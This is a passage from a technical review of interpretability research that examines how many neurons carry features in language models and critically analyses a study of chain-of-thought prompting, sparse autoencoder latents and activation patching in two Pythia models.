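The contrast between early and middle layers also appears in the weights. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers had large input weights and strongly negative biases, which together keep a neuron off unless several matching inputs arrive at once. Theory predicts this pattern for superposition, although Gurnee and colleagues note that other causes could produce it. Chen and colleagues recorded their activations in layer 2, which lies in that first quarter only in the larger of their two models. Relative depth could therefore affect neuron counts as well as sparsity scores.

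Probes needed fewer neurons on average in larger models, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became more localized with size. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and some simple properties of the text were more localized in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations. A larger model can have a dedicated neuron for a feature that smaller models represent poorly, which lowers the count. It can also split a feature into finer ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capitals then needs several neurons, even though each finer feature is localized.

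The same ambiguity affects any probe that needs more than one neuron. A probe for living female soccer players may need three neurons because one feature is spread over three, or because the model has separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. For a broad category such as athletes, researchers can check whether each example activates only one of the neurons, such as the one for that athlete's sport. That check does not help with living female soccer players, because they activate all three neurons together.

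Some features showed no sign of being localized to a few neurons. Sparse probes did poorly at distinguishing false factual claims from true ones, and accuracy kept rising until the probes used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The researchers believe the probe detected a diffuse reaction to unexpected text rather than a feature for falsehood. However, before all their experiments they kept only the 1,024 most promising neurons in a layer, so accuracy may have stopped rising there because the probes had no more neurons to use.

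### Small circuits in a larger model

Later work moved from single features to circuits, the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours. Researchers often build circuits from SAE latents because they assume that features involve too many neurons for a circuit of neurons to be small. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) write that interpretable features, such as those of SAEs, typically combine "extremely many neurons".

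Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. The task was to make a verb agree with its subject, for example to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the output, using 300 pairs of sentences, and kept the top ones as the circuit. On 40 other pairs, they then fixed every neuron outside the circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived:

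faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. The subscripts refer to runs with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact and with the full model. If the three values were 3.6, 0 and 4, faithfulness would be 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, holding the circuit fixed and leaving the rest of the model intact. If the circuit contains everything relevant, this should remove the preference for the correct verb.

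About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, which matched circuits built from SAE latents. A neuron counts twice if it is used at two words in the sentence. The total depends on how the neurons are ranked. With an older technique, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than latent circuits, and a better technique closed the gap. An even better ranking might find a smaller set, so the number of neurons in such a circuit is an upper limit on what the model needs.

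A second task, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, required two steps of reasoning. The researchers used the method to find 257 neurons with a large effect, then selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one that promotes the names of capitals. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. For most of 50 questions of this type, changing a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

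These results do not directly contradict the claim that features are spread over extremely many neurons. A latent's direction can have small weights on thousands of neurons while a few of them produce nearly all of its effect on one task. Counting the neurons with weights above a low threshold would then give a much higher number than counting those whose removal substantially changes that effect. A circuit of 200 neurons also covers a whole behaviour, so its size does not show how many neurons each feature in it uses.

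It is less clear whether the result applies to Pythia. Arora and colleagues found supporting evidence in two Gemma 2 models, but those models, like Llama, have gated feed-forward layers, which Pythia lacks. The researchers suggest that gating may be one reason for the sparsity. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Rotating the residual stream

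A neuron count is informative only if the neurons are meaningful axes to count along, which is doubtful in the residual stream because a rotation of its axes need not change the model's output. To see why, take a stream with four coordinates and a feature with the direction (1, 0, 0, 0), and multiply every vector in the stream by the matrix

R = ½ ×
(1, 1, 1, 1)
(1, −1, 1, −1)
(1, 1, −1, −1)
(1, −1, −1, 1)

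R is a rotation, so it preserves all lengths and angles. It turns the feature's direction into (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), which raises the count from one to four.

The surrounding weights can undo the rotation. Suppose a neuron in the next layer reads the stream with the weights (3, 0, 0, 0), so it receives 3 × 1 = 3 when the feature is present. Rotating these weights as well gives (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), and the neuron now receives 4 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 3. The same holds for a whole weight matrix W, because

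(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. With a matching change to the matrices that write to the stream, every neuron in every layer receives the same input as before, and the model produces the same output.

If the normalisation step only divides the vector by its length, any rotation will do. Pythia's version also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which would turn (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) into zeros. The rotation must therefore not change the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Infinitely many rotations meet this condition, and they can still spread a feature from a few coordinates over hundreds.

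An SAE would not detect the difference either, because nothing in its loss favours directions that use few neurons. If a dictionary D reconstructs the original activations, the rotated dictionary RD reconstructs the rotated ones with the same code, error and L1 penalty. The latents would be active on the same texts, fit the same verbal descriptions and have the same effects when patched, but the number of neurons each one uses would change.

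The original and the rotated model perform the same computation with the same features, so an explanation of one also explains the other. This is a serious problem for the idea that a feature in the residual stream is more interpretable when fewer neurons carry it.

The feed-forward layer is different because its nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The rotation changes the computation, so the surrounding weights cannot undo it. The neurons are the directions along which the layer applies its nonlinearity, so counting them measures a real property of the model.

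Experiments support this. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons for each compound word with the 50 best directions obtained by randomly mixing all neurons in the layer, and the neurons were better predictors. Arora and colleagues compared the feed-forward activations with the layer's output, which is those activations multiplied by the second weight matrix, with no further nonlinearity. Circuits built from the output's coordinates had to be about 100 times larger to work as well as circuits built from the activations.

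### The partial preferred basis of the residual stream

The coordinates of a trained residual stream are less arbitrary than the rotation argument suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached values above 6, in the extreme tails of the distribution, at some point in a large batch of text. If the axes had no special status, a feature would contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, and no coordinate would stand out.

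To measure this without a threshold, they used kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. For a vector with mean zero, it is

K = d Σxᵢ⁴ / (Σxᵢ²)²

If every feature points in a random direction, the coordinates follow a normal distribution and their kurtosis, K, is about 3. The model's activations had a much higher kurtosis. Applying a random rotation to the same activations lowered it to almost exactly 3, so the large values were aligned with the coordinates.

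The researchers then tested whether the normalisation step was the cause, since it treats coordinates slightly differently from other directions. A model trained with a version that treats all directions alike was just as accurate and had, if anything, more extreme values. Rotating this model after training barely changed its error, so the finished model did not depend on its axes. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was about 3. A transformer therefore doesn't need aligned coordinates, and the alignment appears to be a side effect of training.

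The main suspected cause is Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in most language-model training. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, the vector that shows how the error changes with each weight. Adam also divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step, this turns a gradient of (3, 1) into roughly (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees, applying Adam and rotating back gives roughly (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of coordinate axes.

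Elhage and colleagues did not consider it proven that Adam causes the privileged basis, and they suggested further experiments. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, concludes that it does. The post explains that rotating a network's parameters before training and reversing the rotation afterwards gives the same model with plain gradient descent but a different one with Adam.

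High kurtosis in the residual stream shows that some activity is aligned with the axes, but not that ordinary features use few coordinates, so it gives only limited support for counting neurons there. Like the concentration scores, kurtosis can depend on a single outlier. If one of 1,280 normally distributed coordinates rises to 20 standard deviations, K goes from 3 to about 74, while the features in the other coordinates may point in any direction.

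Researchers could directly test whether features align with the stream's coordinates by randomly rotating the directions of an SAE trained on the stream and counting the neurons per feature again. If the two counts are similar, the features are no more localized than random directions. If the original counts are much lower, training has aligned the features with the coordinates to some extent. Even then, the low counts would only reflect how training arranged the features, since the rotated model would work equally well.

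Another approach is to train models in which the coordinates matter more. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) force most of a model's weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Rotating the coordinates would fill in those zeros, so the model cannot be rotated freely. Its circuits often contained neurons and residual-stream coordinates that corresponded to natural concepts. However, sparser weights made models of a given size less capable.

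### Comparing models of different widths

Pythia-2.8B has five times as many residual-stream coordinates as Pythia-70M, which affects any comparison of neuron counts between them. The squared weights of a unit-length direction add up to 1, so if the direction is spread over all d coordinates, a typical weight is about 1/√d. That is 0.044 for the smaller model's 512 coordinates and 0.020 for the larger model's 2,560.

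The same threshold therefore means different things in the two models. The table below gives the expected count for a random direction, which is spread across neurons about as widely as a feature can be.

| Threshold | Count at width 512 | Count at width 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 420 | 1,569 |
| 0.05 | 132 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 12 | 0 |

Features in the larger model seem to use almost four times as many neurons as those in the smaller model at a threshold of 0.01, but fewer than a quarter as many at 0.05. Both differences come from width alone, because the directions are equally random in both models.

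Scaling the threshold with 1/√d and reporting the count as a share of all coordinates removes this effect. A threshold of 2/√d is 0.088 at width 512 and 0.040 at width 2,560, and about 4.6% of a random direction's weights exceed it in either model. The participation ratio does not use a threshold. When it is computed on a direction's weights and divided by d, it equals 1/K, which is about one third for a random direction at any width and close to zero for a localized feature.

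Removal tests have a similar problem. Removing one French neuron raised the error on French text by 8% in Pythia-70M, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many feed-forward neurons. French may be less localized in the larger model, or each neuron may matter less because there are more of them.

Someone who wants to examine a feature's neurons by hand needs to know the absolute number, because five neurons take the same effort to examine in a narrow model as in a wide one. Comparing how concentrated features are in different models requires the share of neurons instead, together with the share for random directions at the same width.

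## What chain-of-thought prompting did to activations in two Pythia models

Chen and colleagues investigated whether the steps a model writes under a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt reflect how it reaches its answer. They treated sparser activations as one sign that the steps do, because researchers often associate sparsity with interpretability. They compared a model's activations on a maths problem alone with its activations when worked examples preceded the problem.

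### One problem, two prompts

Chen and colleagues used the training set of GSM8K, which contains about 7,500 grade-school maths word problems with numerical answers. They gave each problem to the model in two forms. The CoT form begins with the same three examples and their detailed solutions, followed by the current question after "Q:", and ends with "A:". The direct form contains only the current problem. Neither form includes the current problem's answer.

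The researchers used the published weights of Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B without changing them, so any difference in activations between the two prompt forms comes from the input. For each prompt, they recorded the residual stream vector at layer 2 for the final token. The "neurons" in this study are the coordinates of that vector, 512 for Pythia-70M and 2,560 for Pythia-2.8B.

In the AAAI version, Chen and colleagues justify choosing layer 2 by citing Cunningham and colleagues, who found that SAE features in the residual stream are easier to interpret in early layers than in deep ones. That is a reason to expect readable latents at layer 2, but it doesn't suggest that the model reasons there. TransformerLens, the software library they used, numbers layers from 0, so the recorded vector is the final token's embedding plus the output of two or three layers, depending on whether they read it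 before or after layer 2. Pythia-2.8B has at least 29 more layers after that point. Chen's master's thesis, an earlier account of the same experiments, cites a study of LLaMA-2 7B in which the shift from processing the context to step-by-step reasoning happened in the middle layers. A difference at layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B therefore probably has more to do with how the model reads the prompt than with how it solves the problem.

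Chen and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each model and prompt type at dictionary ratios of 4 and 8, which gives 2,048 or 4,096 latents for the smaller model and 10,240 or 20,480 for the larger. They trained several variants and analyzed what they call a representative subset, without giving a rule for the choice. They describe ratio 4 as lower sparsity and ratio 8 as higher, but reverse the labels in one passage of the appendix. The ratio sets the dictionary's size, while the code's sparsity depends mainly on the penalty λ, whose value they don't report.

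These dictionaries are large for the amount of data. With one vector per problem, an SAE for the larger model has about 7,500 training vectors and at least 10,240 latents, so each problem could in principle have its own latent. Researchers usually train SAEs on millions of vectors. The difficulty would disappear if the SAEs had learned from every token of every prompt, but Chen and colleagues describe the final-token vector as the input for feature extraction.

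### Sparser activations and smaller neuron counts

In both models, residual activations were sparser under the chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt than under the direct prompt. With CoT, most coordinates were near zero and a few were strongly active, while the direct prompt gave more coordinates moderate or high values. The contrast was sharper in Pythia-2.8B, where the direct prompt produced a heavier tail of high values and the CoT prompt left almost all coordinates low.

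Chen and colleagues present this result as two graphs, one for each model. They give no sparsity percentages, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is not. They also report no statistical test for it, although they do report tests for their patching results and explanation scores. In the main text of the 2025 preprint, they call the CoT activations "significantly sparser". In the published version, they dropped "significantly" from that sentence but kept it in the abstract and a figure caption.

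They then counted the neurons that each latent activates, at thresholds from 0.0 to 1.0. Under the direct prompt, latents often involved many neurons, and the number was higher in the larger model at every threshold. Under the CoT prompt, latents in both models tended to involve only a few. The count varied more across latents in Pythia-2.8B, where many involved just a handful of neurons and others involved far more.

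The condition with the fewest active neurons overall also has the largest differences between features, which Chen and colleagues remark may seem paradoxical. But the average can fall while the spread grows. If 20 features use 50 neurons each, the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 0. If 18 of them use 5 neurons each and the other two use 100 each, the average falls to 14.5 and the standard deviation rises to 28.5.

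The larger model's width could also explain part of the spread, since with five times as many coordinates, the counts and their standard deviation can be five times as large. Comparing the two prompts within one model avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues claim that the counts also vary more under CoT within Pythia-2.8B, but they don't report a variance for either comparison.

Chen and colleagues wrote of "a clear scale threshold" in their preprint's abstract, because patching CoT latents into a direct run helped only the larger model. They changed this to "a clear contrast for these two scales" in the published abstract. The later wording fits the evidence better, since two models cannot show whether an effect sets in abruptly or grows gradually with size. "Threshold" would not describe the sparsity result either, because the sparsity effect appeared in both models. The Pythia family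 includes several sizes between these two, so a follow-up study could trace how the effect changes with size.

### From varied counts to strategic allocation

Chen and colleagues interpret the varied counts as a sign that a CoT prompt leads the larger model to allocate its limited resources "more strategically", using only a few neurons for some features and many for more complex ones. They suggest that this may underlie Pythia-2.8B's better performance on multi-step problems. They also argue that it may indirectly reduce superposition by compressing activations and separating features.

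Only the first two steps of this argument rest on measurements.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Latents involve fewer neurons under CoT | Neuron counts |
| The counts vary more in the larger model | Neuron counts |
| Latents with high counts represent more complex features | No measure of complexity |
| The model allocates neurons according to need | Interpretation of the varied counts |
| This allocation helps with multi-step problems | No test, and no accuracy figures |

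To test the third step, researchers would need a measure of complexity that does not depend on neuron counts. They could, for example, measure how much of the preceding text a latent responds to, then check whether latents that respond to more text also involve more neurons. Chen acknowledges in the thesis that, because of superposition, the number of neurons per feature may not reflect true complexity.

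Varied counts could also come from SAE training. A latent that is never active during training receives no updates, so its direction stays near its random starting point and has small weights on nearly all neurons. Training may concentrate the directions of other latents in far fewer neurons. The CoT vectors probably resemble one another more than the direct ones do, because every CoT prompt contains the same examples and ends in the same token. A dictionary trained on such similar vectors could have many unused latents. With a low threshold on the weights, a mix of trained and unused latents would have widely varying counts even if the model did not allocate neurons by complexity.

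The argument about superposition has a different problem. A prompt does not change the directions of features, so it cannot change how much they overlap. It could still reduce interference by activating fewer features at once, or features whose directions overlap less. Showing this would require the number of active latents and the angles between their directions, measured with the same dictionary for both prompts, and a count of neurons per latent gives neither.

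Chen and colleagues write that CoT prompting improves reasoning, but they report no GSM8K accuracy for either Pythia model, so it is unclear whether either one reasoned better with the worked examples. Wei and colleagues saw gains from CoT prompting only in models of around 100 billion parameters, more than 35 times the size of Pythia-2.8B.

### Which tokens and which threshold

The published sparsity score is the share of coordinates within ε of zero, averaged over T positions. In the thesis, Chen defines T as the number of tokens in the input, and describes the score as covering the whole sequence. Yet both the thesis and the paper state that the researchers recorded activations only at the final token of each prompt. The score would compare entire prompts under the first description but only their final tokens under the second.

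If the score does cover the whole sequence, it averages in the activations on the three worked examples. These are the same in every CoT prompt, because each token in Pythia can draw only on the tokens before it. If the examples take up 200 tokens and the question 50, then 80% of the activations in the average are the same for every question. The experiment would mostly compare the text of three worked examples with the text of thousands of questions.

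If the score covers only the final token, it may mainly compare activations on a colon with activations on a question mark, unless the researchers also added "A:" to the direct prompts. The token's own embedding may still make up much of the residual stream after only two or three layers.

The threshold raises a further doubt. As an example of ε, Chen gives 1 × 10⁻⁵, a value small enough to filter out only numerical noise. If a coordinate follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the probability that it lies within ε of zero is about

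0.8 × ε / s

With s = 0.1, the score is 0.00008, or about one coordinate in 12,500. A vector in the larger model has only 2,560 coordinates. Shrinking all activations to a tenth of their size would raise the score to only 0.0008. Both prompts would therefore score almost zero at this threshold, which would not support the conclusion that most neurons are inactive under CoT.

The graphs must therefore use a higher threshold or show something other than the score. The second explanation fits the appendix, where Chen and colleagues describe the distributions of activation values as broader under the direct prompt. A narrower distribution of raw values can simply mean a shorter vector, and the next layer's normalisation would largely undo that difference in length.

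### Neuron counts from unmatched dictionaries

Neither the paper nor the thesis defines how to count a latent's neurons. Chen refers to "significantly activated neurons per SAE feature" but does not state which quantity must exceed the threshold, and at least three counting rules fit that phrase.

The simplest rule is to count the large weights in the latent's direction. Another is to multiply the weights by the latent's value before counting. A third is to take the inputs on which a latent is active and count the residual stream coordinates that exceed the threshold, but this count would include the contributions of every other active latent. If a CoT prompt left fewer coordinates above the threshold overall, the counts for most latents would fall automatically, and the finding about features would be the finding about overall sparsity in another form.

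Under the direct prompt, latents in the larger model reportedly involve more neurons than those in the smaller one at each threshold from 0.0 to 1.0, which counts against the simplest rule. Directions of length 1 would allow little difference at high thresholds, whatever the width of the model. The counts probably depend on the size of the activations, or on directions whose lengths are not fixed. Chen describes using the same weights for the encoder and the decoder, as Cunningham and colleagues did, but doesn't mention fixing the length of the directions.

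The comparison between prompts also treats latents from different dictionaries as if they corresponded. Chen and colleagues trained the two dictionaries separately, so the latents in one are not matched to those in the other, and the two sets may represent different things. Yet in the appendix they write that "the same features" involve a broader set of neurons under the direct prompt than under CoT.

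Researchers could look for matching features by computing the cosine similarity between each direction in the CoT dictionary and each direction in the other. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, so pairs with a similarity close to 1 would be good candidates for the same feature. But these pairs would also have nearly the same weights, and so nearly the same neuron counts under the simplest counting rule. A large difference between the average counts would have to come mainly from latents without a close match. It would show that the dictionaries contain different features, not that one feature uses fewer neurons when the prompt contains reasoning.

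Some difference would arise even with the same prompt, because two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different dictionaries. Training several SAEs on the direct-prompt activations alone would show how much the average neuron count varies by chance. Chen and colleagues trained multiple variants but do not report how much their counts differed.

### Other differences between the prompts

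The CoT format adds length, examples and reasoning, repeats the labels "Q:" and "A:", and ends in a colon. Chen and colleagues still consider their comparison fair because both conditions used the same problems and processing, with only the input format changed.

The researchers also recorded the activations at the final token of the prompt, before the models had generated any reasoning. The sparsity results therefore apply to models that have just read three solved problems and a new question. They don't show whether activations also become sparser while a model works through its own steps.

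Prompt length alone could plausibly produce the reported effect. In each layer, attention adds to the residual stream a weighted average of vectors computed from the current and earlier tokens. Averages of many dissimilar vectors tend to be short. If n vectors of length 1 point in independent random directions, their plain average has a length of about 1/√n, which is 0.14 for 50 tokens and 0.06 for 250. The effect would be weaker in practice, because real attention is more selective than a plain average and the vectors from real tokens are less varied than random ones. A longer prompt would still make the coordinates smaller and bring more of them near zero, whatever the prompt was about.

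The wording of the examples may also influence the latents. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which a behaviour such as reasoning can take many equivalent forms but reliably comes with the same verbal cue. A sparsity penalty can then keep the cue and suppress the rest.

The SAE loss shows how this can happen. With λ = 0.4, the penalty lowers each latent's value by λ/2 = 0.2. Suppose a cue such as "therefore" has a strength of 1, while the reasoning is spread over ten orthogonal directions of strength 0.1 each. The latent for the cue stays active at 0.8, but the other ten drop to zero. A researcher who compares latents on reasoning text and other text would find a clear "reasoning" latent that actually responds to a word. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the fixed examples and recurring labels could be such cues.

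The models also may not have received the whole CoT prompt. Chen and colleagues limited the input to 256 tokens. They write in the appendix that they avoided truncation "subject only to" this maximum, which leaves unclear what happened to longer prompts, and they don't give the length of their three examples. The short tennis-ball example from Wei and colleagues takes about 70 tokens with its solution. Three examples of that length would fill about 210 tokens and leave about 46 for the current problem, fewer than many GSM8K questions need.

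The effect would depend on which end of the prompt the software cut. Cutting the beginning would remove part of the first example. Cutting the end, the default in the HuggingFace software the researchers used, would remove the final "A:" and part of the question. If the examples alone exceeded 256 tokens, every CoT input would be the same 256 tokens, and the recorded vector would be identical for all 7,500 problems. Finding that the CoT vectors vary between problems would rule out this extreme case. Readers should be able to check both the truncation and the counting rule in the study's code, which the paper links to.

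### Prompts that would separate reasoning from format

To find out which difference matters, researchers could add prompts that share only some of the CoT prompt's properties. The prompts below all end with the current question and "A:", so their final token is the same.

| Prompt | Shared with the CoT prompt | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Final token | Length, examples, steps |
| Unrelated text before the question | Length | Examples, steps |
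| Three examples with answers only | Examples and labels | Length, steps |
| Three examples with dots instead of steps | Examples, labels and length | Steps |
| Three examples with shuffled steps | Examples, labels, length and words | Logical order |

If unrelated text of the same length made the activations as sparse as the worked examples did, length would be enough to explain the result. If examples with dots had the same effect but unrelated text did not, the solved problems or their labels would be the more likely cause. Evidence for an effect of the reasoning itself would have to come from the last row, where only the order of the words differs.

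Each of these prompts has weaknesses. A long row of dots is unusual text and may produce unusual activations. Answer-only examples are shorter than worked ones, and adding more of them to match the length changes the number of examples. Shuffling the steps could make little difference at layer 2 even if the logic of the examples matters a lot in later layers, because a model may need many layers to detect a misplaced step. The comparison would have to include several layers, especially in Pythia-2.8B.

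The measurements would also have to be the same for every prompt, with one SAE trained on activations from all conditions, one stated rule for counting neurons, and a sparsity score that does not change when the whole vector shrinks.

All these prompts still test how a model reads. To study reasoning as it happens, researchers would have to record activations while the model writes its steps and compare them with activations while it writes something else of similar length, such as a paraphrase of the question. They would also need a model that solves more problems when it writes out the steps, since otherwise the text could look like reasoning without contributing to the answer.

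## Whether the effect of a reasoning prompt sits in few features or many

Sparser activations under a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt would matter more if the few active features also influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this in the same two Pythia models by copying latent values from a CoT run into a run with the direct prompt. In the larger model, copying two latents made the correct answer much more probable, but copying randomly chosen latents often increased its probability more. The researchers concluded that the useful information is spread across many latents. But their procedure changes more than the chosen latents, which could explain both results.

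### Copying latents from one run to another

For each maths problem, the researchers encoded the layer-2 vectors from both runs with an SAE, copied the values of K latents from the CoT code into the direct code, and ran the remaining layers on the decoded result. They then measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed:

ΔlogP = log P_patched(answer) − log P_baseline(answer)

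With natural logarithms, a gain of 2.5 multiplies the answer's probability by about 12. The model may still get the problem wrong, since the probability could rise only from 0.0001 to 0.0012. In the thesis, Chen first considers measuring the numerical distance between the model's answer and the correct one, but rejects this because a closer number need not come from better reasoning.

The Top-K rule selects the K latents whose values differ most between the two runs, while the Random-K rule selects K latents at random. K ranged from 2 to 128 in the preprint and from 1 to 256 in the published version, with up to 1,000 prompt pairs per condition. The table gives the Top-K results in both directions, including the reverse test, in which values from the direct run replace those in the CoT run.

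| Model and dictionary ratio | CoT values into direct run | Direct values into CoT run |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, ratio 4 | Falls after K = 4, to about −8 | Falls slightly less steeply |
| Pythia-70M, ratio 8 | Below zero throughout, lowest about −3 | About +3 at K = 2, then about +1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, ratio 4 | Above +2.5 at K = 2, then about +1.8 | Roughly flat |
| Pythia-2.8B, ratio 8 | Above +3.2 at K = 2, then about +2.4 | Rises gradually |

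Chen and colleagues take the first column as evidence that CoT latents help the larger model and not the smaller one. In Pythia-2.8B, copying the top 20 latents produced a gain on most individual problems. In Pythia-70M, gains and losses were about equally common, and some reached 30 in either direction, a factor of about ten trillion.

The second column is harder to reconcile with their interpretation. In Pythia-70M at ratio 8, copying two latents from the direct run, whose prompt contained no reasoning, into the CoT run raised the answer's log-probability by about 3, nearly as much as the best result in the larger model. For Pythia-2.8B at the same ratio, the curve rises, which by the researchers' formula means that the correct answer is becoming more probable, yet they write that the rise shows direct values eroding the CoT run's performance.

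They report p < 0.001 for all patching effects, so the changes in probability are unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't show what caused them.

### Why random latents might win

Chen and colleagues argue that the signal is spread across many latents, even though the Top-K curves for the larger model are highest at K = 2, which would normally suggest that the effect sits in very few. They found that random choices of latents often beat the top ones. Their explanation is that many moderately active latents carry useful information, and random sampling is more likely to include these than the Top-K rule, which picks "local peaks".

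Choosing latents at random would work better than choosing those that change most only if the latents that change most contribute less than average. A spread-out signal alone would not be enough. Suppose 100 latents differ between the runs and together add 3 to the log-probability. If each contributes the same amount, any 20 of them add 0.6, however they are chosen. If the 20 that change most add only 0.2 in total and the other 80 add 2.8, a random 20 still add 0.6 on average.

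In this example, the gain from randomly chosen latents also grows with K, from 0.06 at K = 2 to the full 3 at K = 100. A large gain from two random latents would require enough redundancy that almost any pair could produce the same gain as the whole set. Top and random choices would then perform about equally well.

The researchers also cite the varied neuron counts of CoT latents as an explanation. But a latent's neuron count does not show how many latents influence the answer. A single latent with a direction spread over 2,000 coordinates could produce the entire effect.

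It also matters which latents Random-K can draw from. It is described as drawing from the full dictionary in the setup but from "CoT-activated features" in the results, which is a very different control.

At ratio 4, the larger model's dictionary has 10,240 latents. If 100 of them differ between the two runs (an illustrative figure), a random 20 from the full dictionary contains

20 × 100 / 10,240 ≈ 0.2

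differing latents on average. The other latents have the same value in both runs, usually zero, so copying them does nothing. In about 82% of cases, none of the 20 would differ and the patch would leave the code exactly as it was. With K = 2, that share is 98%. Random patches of this kind should have almost no effect, so if they beat the Top-K patches, the gain must come from another part of the procedure.

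If the random latents instead came from those active under the CoT prompt, most patches would change something. But the Top-K rule could still select latents that are active only in the direct run, which the random rule would never select. Patching sets these latents to zero. The Top-K rule may therefore perform worse because it deletes information about the current question, even if the CoT information is concentrated in a few latents. A fairer control would draw at random from all latents that differ between the runs and match the total size of the change.

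Chen and colleagues illustrate the advantage of random choices with a single example, in which the model's "confidence in generating correct answers improves from 1.2 to 4.3". Neither number can be a probability, which is at most 1, or a log-probability, which is at most 0. They may be the gains in log-probability from Top-K and Random-K patching, which would multiply the answer's probability by about 3 and 74 respectively. But the abstract cites the same numbers right after claiming that CoT makes the larger model's activations sparser and its features more interpretable, as if they measured the effect of the prompt. The paper doesn't give the units or the value of K.

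### The missing test at K = 0

The patched run differs from the baseline in two ways. It has new values for K latents, and it runs on a vector that the SAE has rebuilt. According to the formula in Chen's thesis, the patched vector is the decoder applied to the patched code, without Cunningham and colleagues' correction for what the SAE failed to capture.

Let P(z) be the probability of the correct answer when the layer-2 vector is z, x the original vector from the direct run, h its code, h′ the patched code, and D the decoder. If the baseline is the untouched direct run, the reported change is the sum of two effects:

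ΔlogP = [log P(Dh) − log P(x)] + [log P(Dh′) − log P(Dh)]

The first bracket is the effect of reconstruction, and the second is the effect of the copied latents. Encoding and decoding the direct run without copying any latents (K = 0) would measure the first effect on its own. Chen and colleagues do not report this control.

Reconstruction usually makes a model's predictions worse overall, but it can still raise the probability of an unlikely answer by spreading probability more evenly across all tokens. Suppose the answer is a single token with a probability of one in a million. If reconstruction moves the prediction halfway towards equal probability for each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens, the answer's probability rises to about 10.5 in a million. This is a gain of 2.35 in log-probability, close to the reported values, even though reconstruction has added no information about the problem.

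The possible explanations predict different curves:

| Source of the gain | K = 0 | Top-K | Random-K, full dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few latents | 0 | Jumps, then levels off | Near 0 |
| Many latents | 0 | Rises gradually | Rises slowly from near 0 |
| Reconstruction | Already high | Starts high, then drifts | Stays near its K = 0 value |

The last row fits the Pythia-2.8B results best, because the gain is large at the smallest reported K and doesn't grow afterwards. If copying the most different latents slightly disrupts the computation, the Top-K curve would fall from its starting value and the Random-K curve would stay above it. Reconstruction could also explain why values from the direct run helped the CoT run in Pythia-70M, since patching in either direction involves decoding. This remains a hypothesis without the K = 0 result, which would take little compute to obtain.

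The researchers also don't specify which of their two SAEs encodes the runs for patching. If each run has its own SAE, latents with the same number don't correspond. Latent 57 might respond to colons in the CoT SAE and to amounts of money in the direct one. Copying its value would then turn a strong colon signal into a strong money signal, and ranking latents by the difference between the two values would be meaningless.

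Using the same SAE for both runs avoids this mismatch, but that SAE has been trained on only one kind of prompt. An SAE trained on CoT prompts may reconstruct activations from direct prompts badly. It can also rebuild them only from directions it learned on CoT prompts, so the result could resemble a CoT vector before any latents are copied. A gain at K = 0 might then reflect the CoT prompt after all, but it would come from the SAE as a whole and wouldn't show how many latents matter. The study's code should show which SAE the researchers used. Repeating the K = 0 test with both SAEs would show how much the choice matters.

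### A signal to answer or a step towards the answer

Even a gain that came entirely from the copied latents might have little to do with reasoning. The CoT prompt ends in "A:", which indicates that an answer comes next. If the direct prompt ends with the question itself, the model may predict another sentence instead. Copying a latent that represents the end of "A:" would then raise the probability of numbers in general. The probability of the correct answer, say 18, might rise twelvefold, but so might that of a wrong answer such as 24.

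Researchers could check for this by also measuring the gain for wrong answers, and counting only how much more the correct answer gains. They could also patch in CoT values from a different problem. If those values helped just as much, the patch would be transferring something common to all CoT prompts, such as their format, rather than a partial solution to the current problem.

The interpretation of this result also depends on where in the output Chen and colleagues score the answer, which they don't describe. Under a CoT prompt, the model should write its working first. If the copied latents have the same effect, the next token should start an explanation, and an immediate numerical answer should become less probable. A rise in the answer's probability straight after the prompt would therefore be odd evidence for a reasoning mode.

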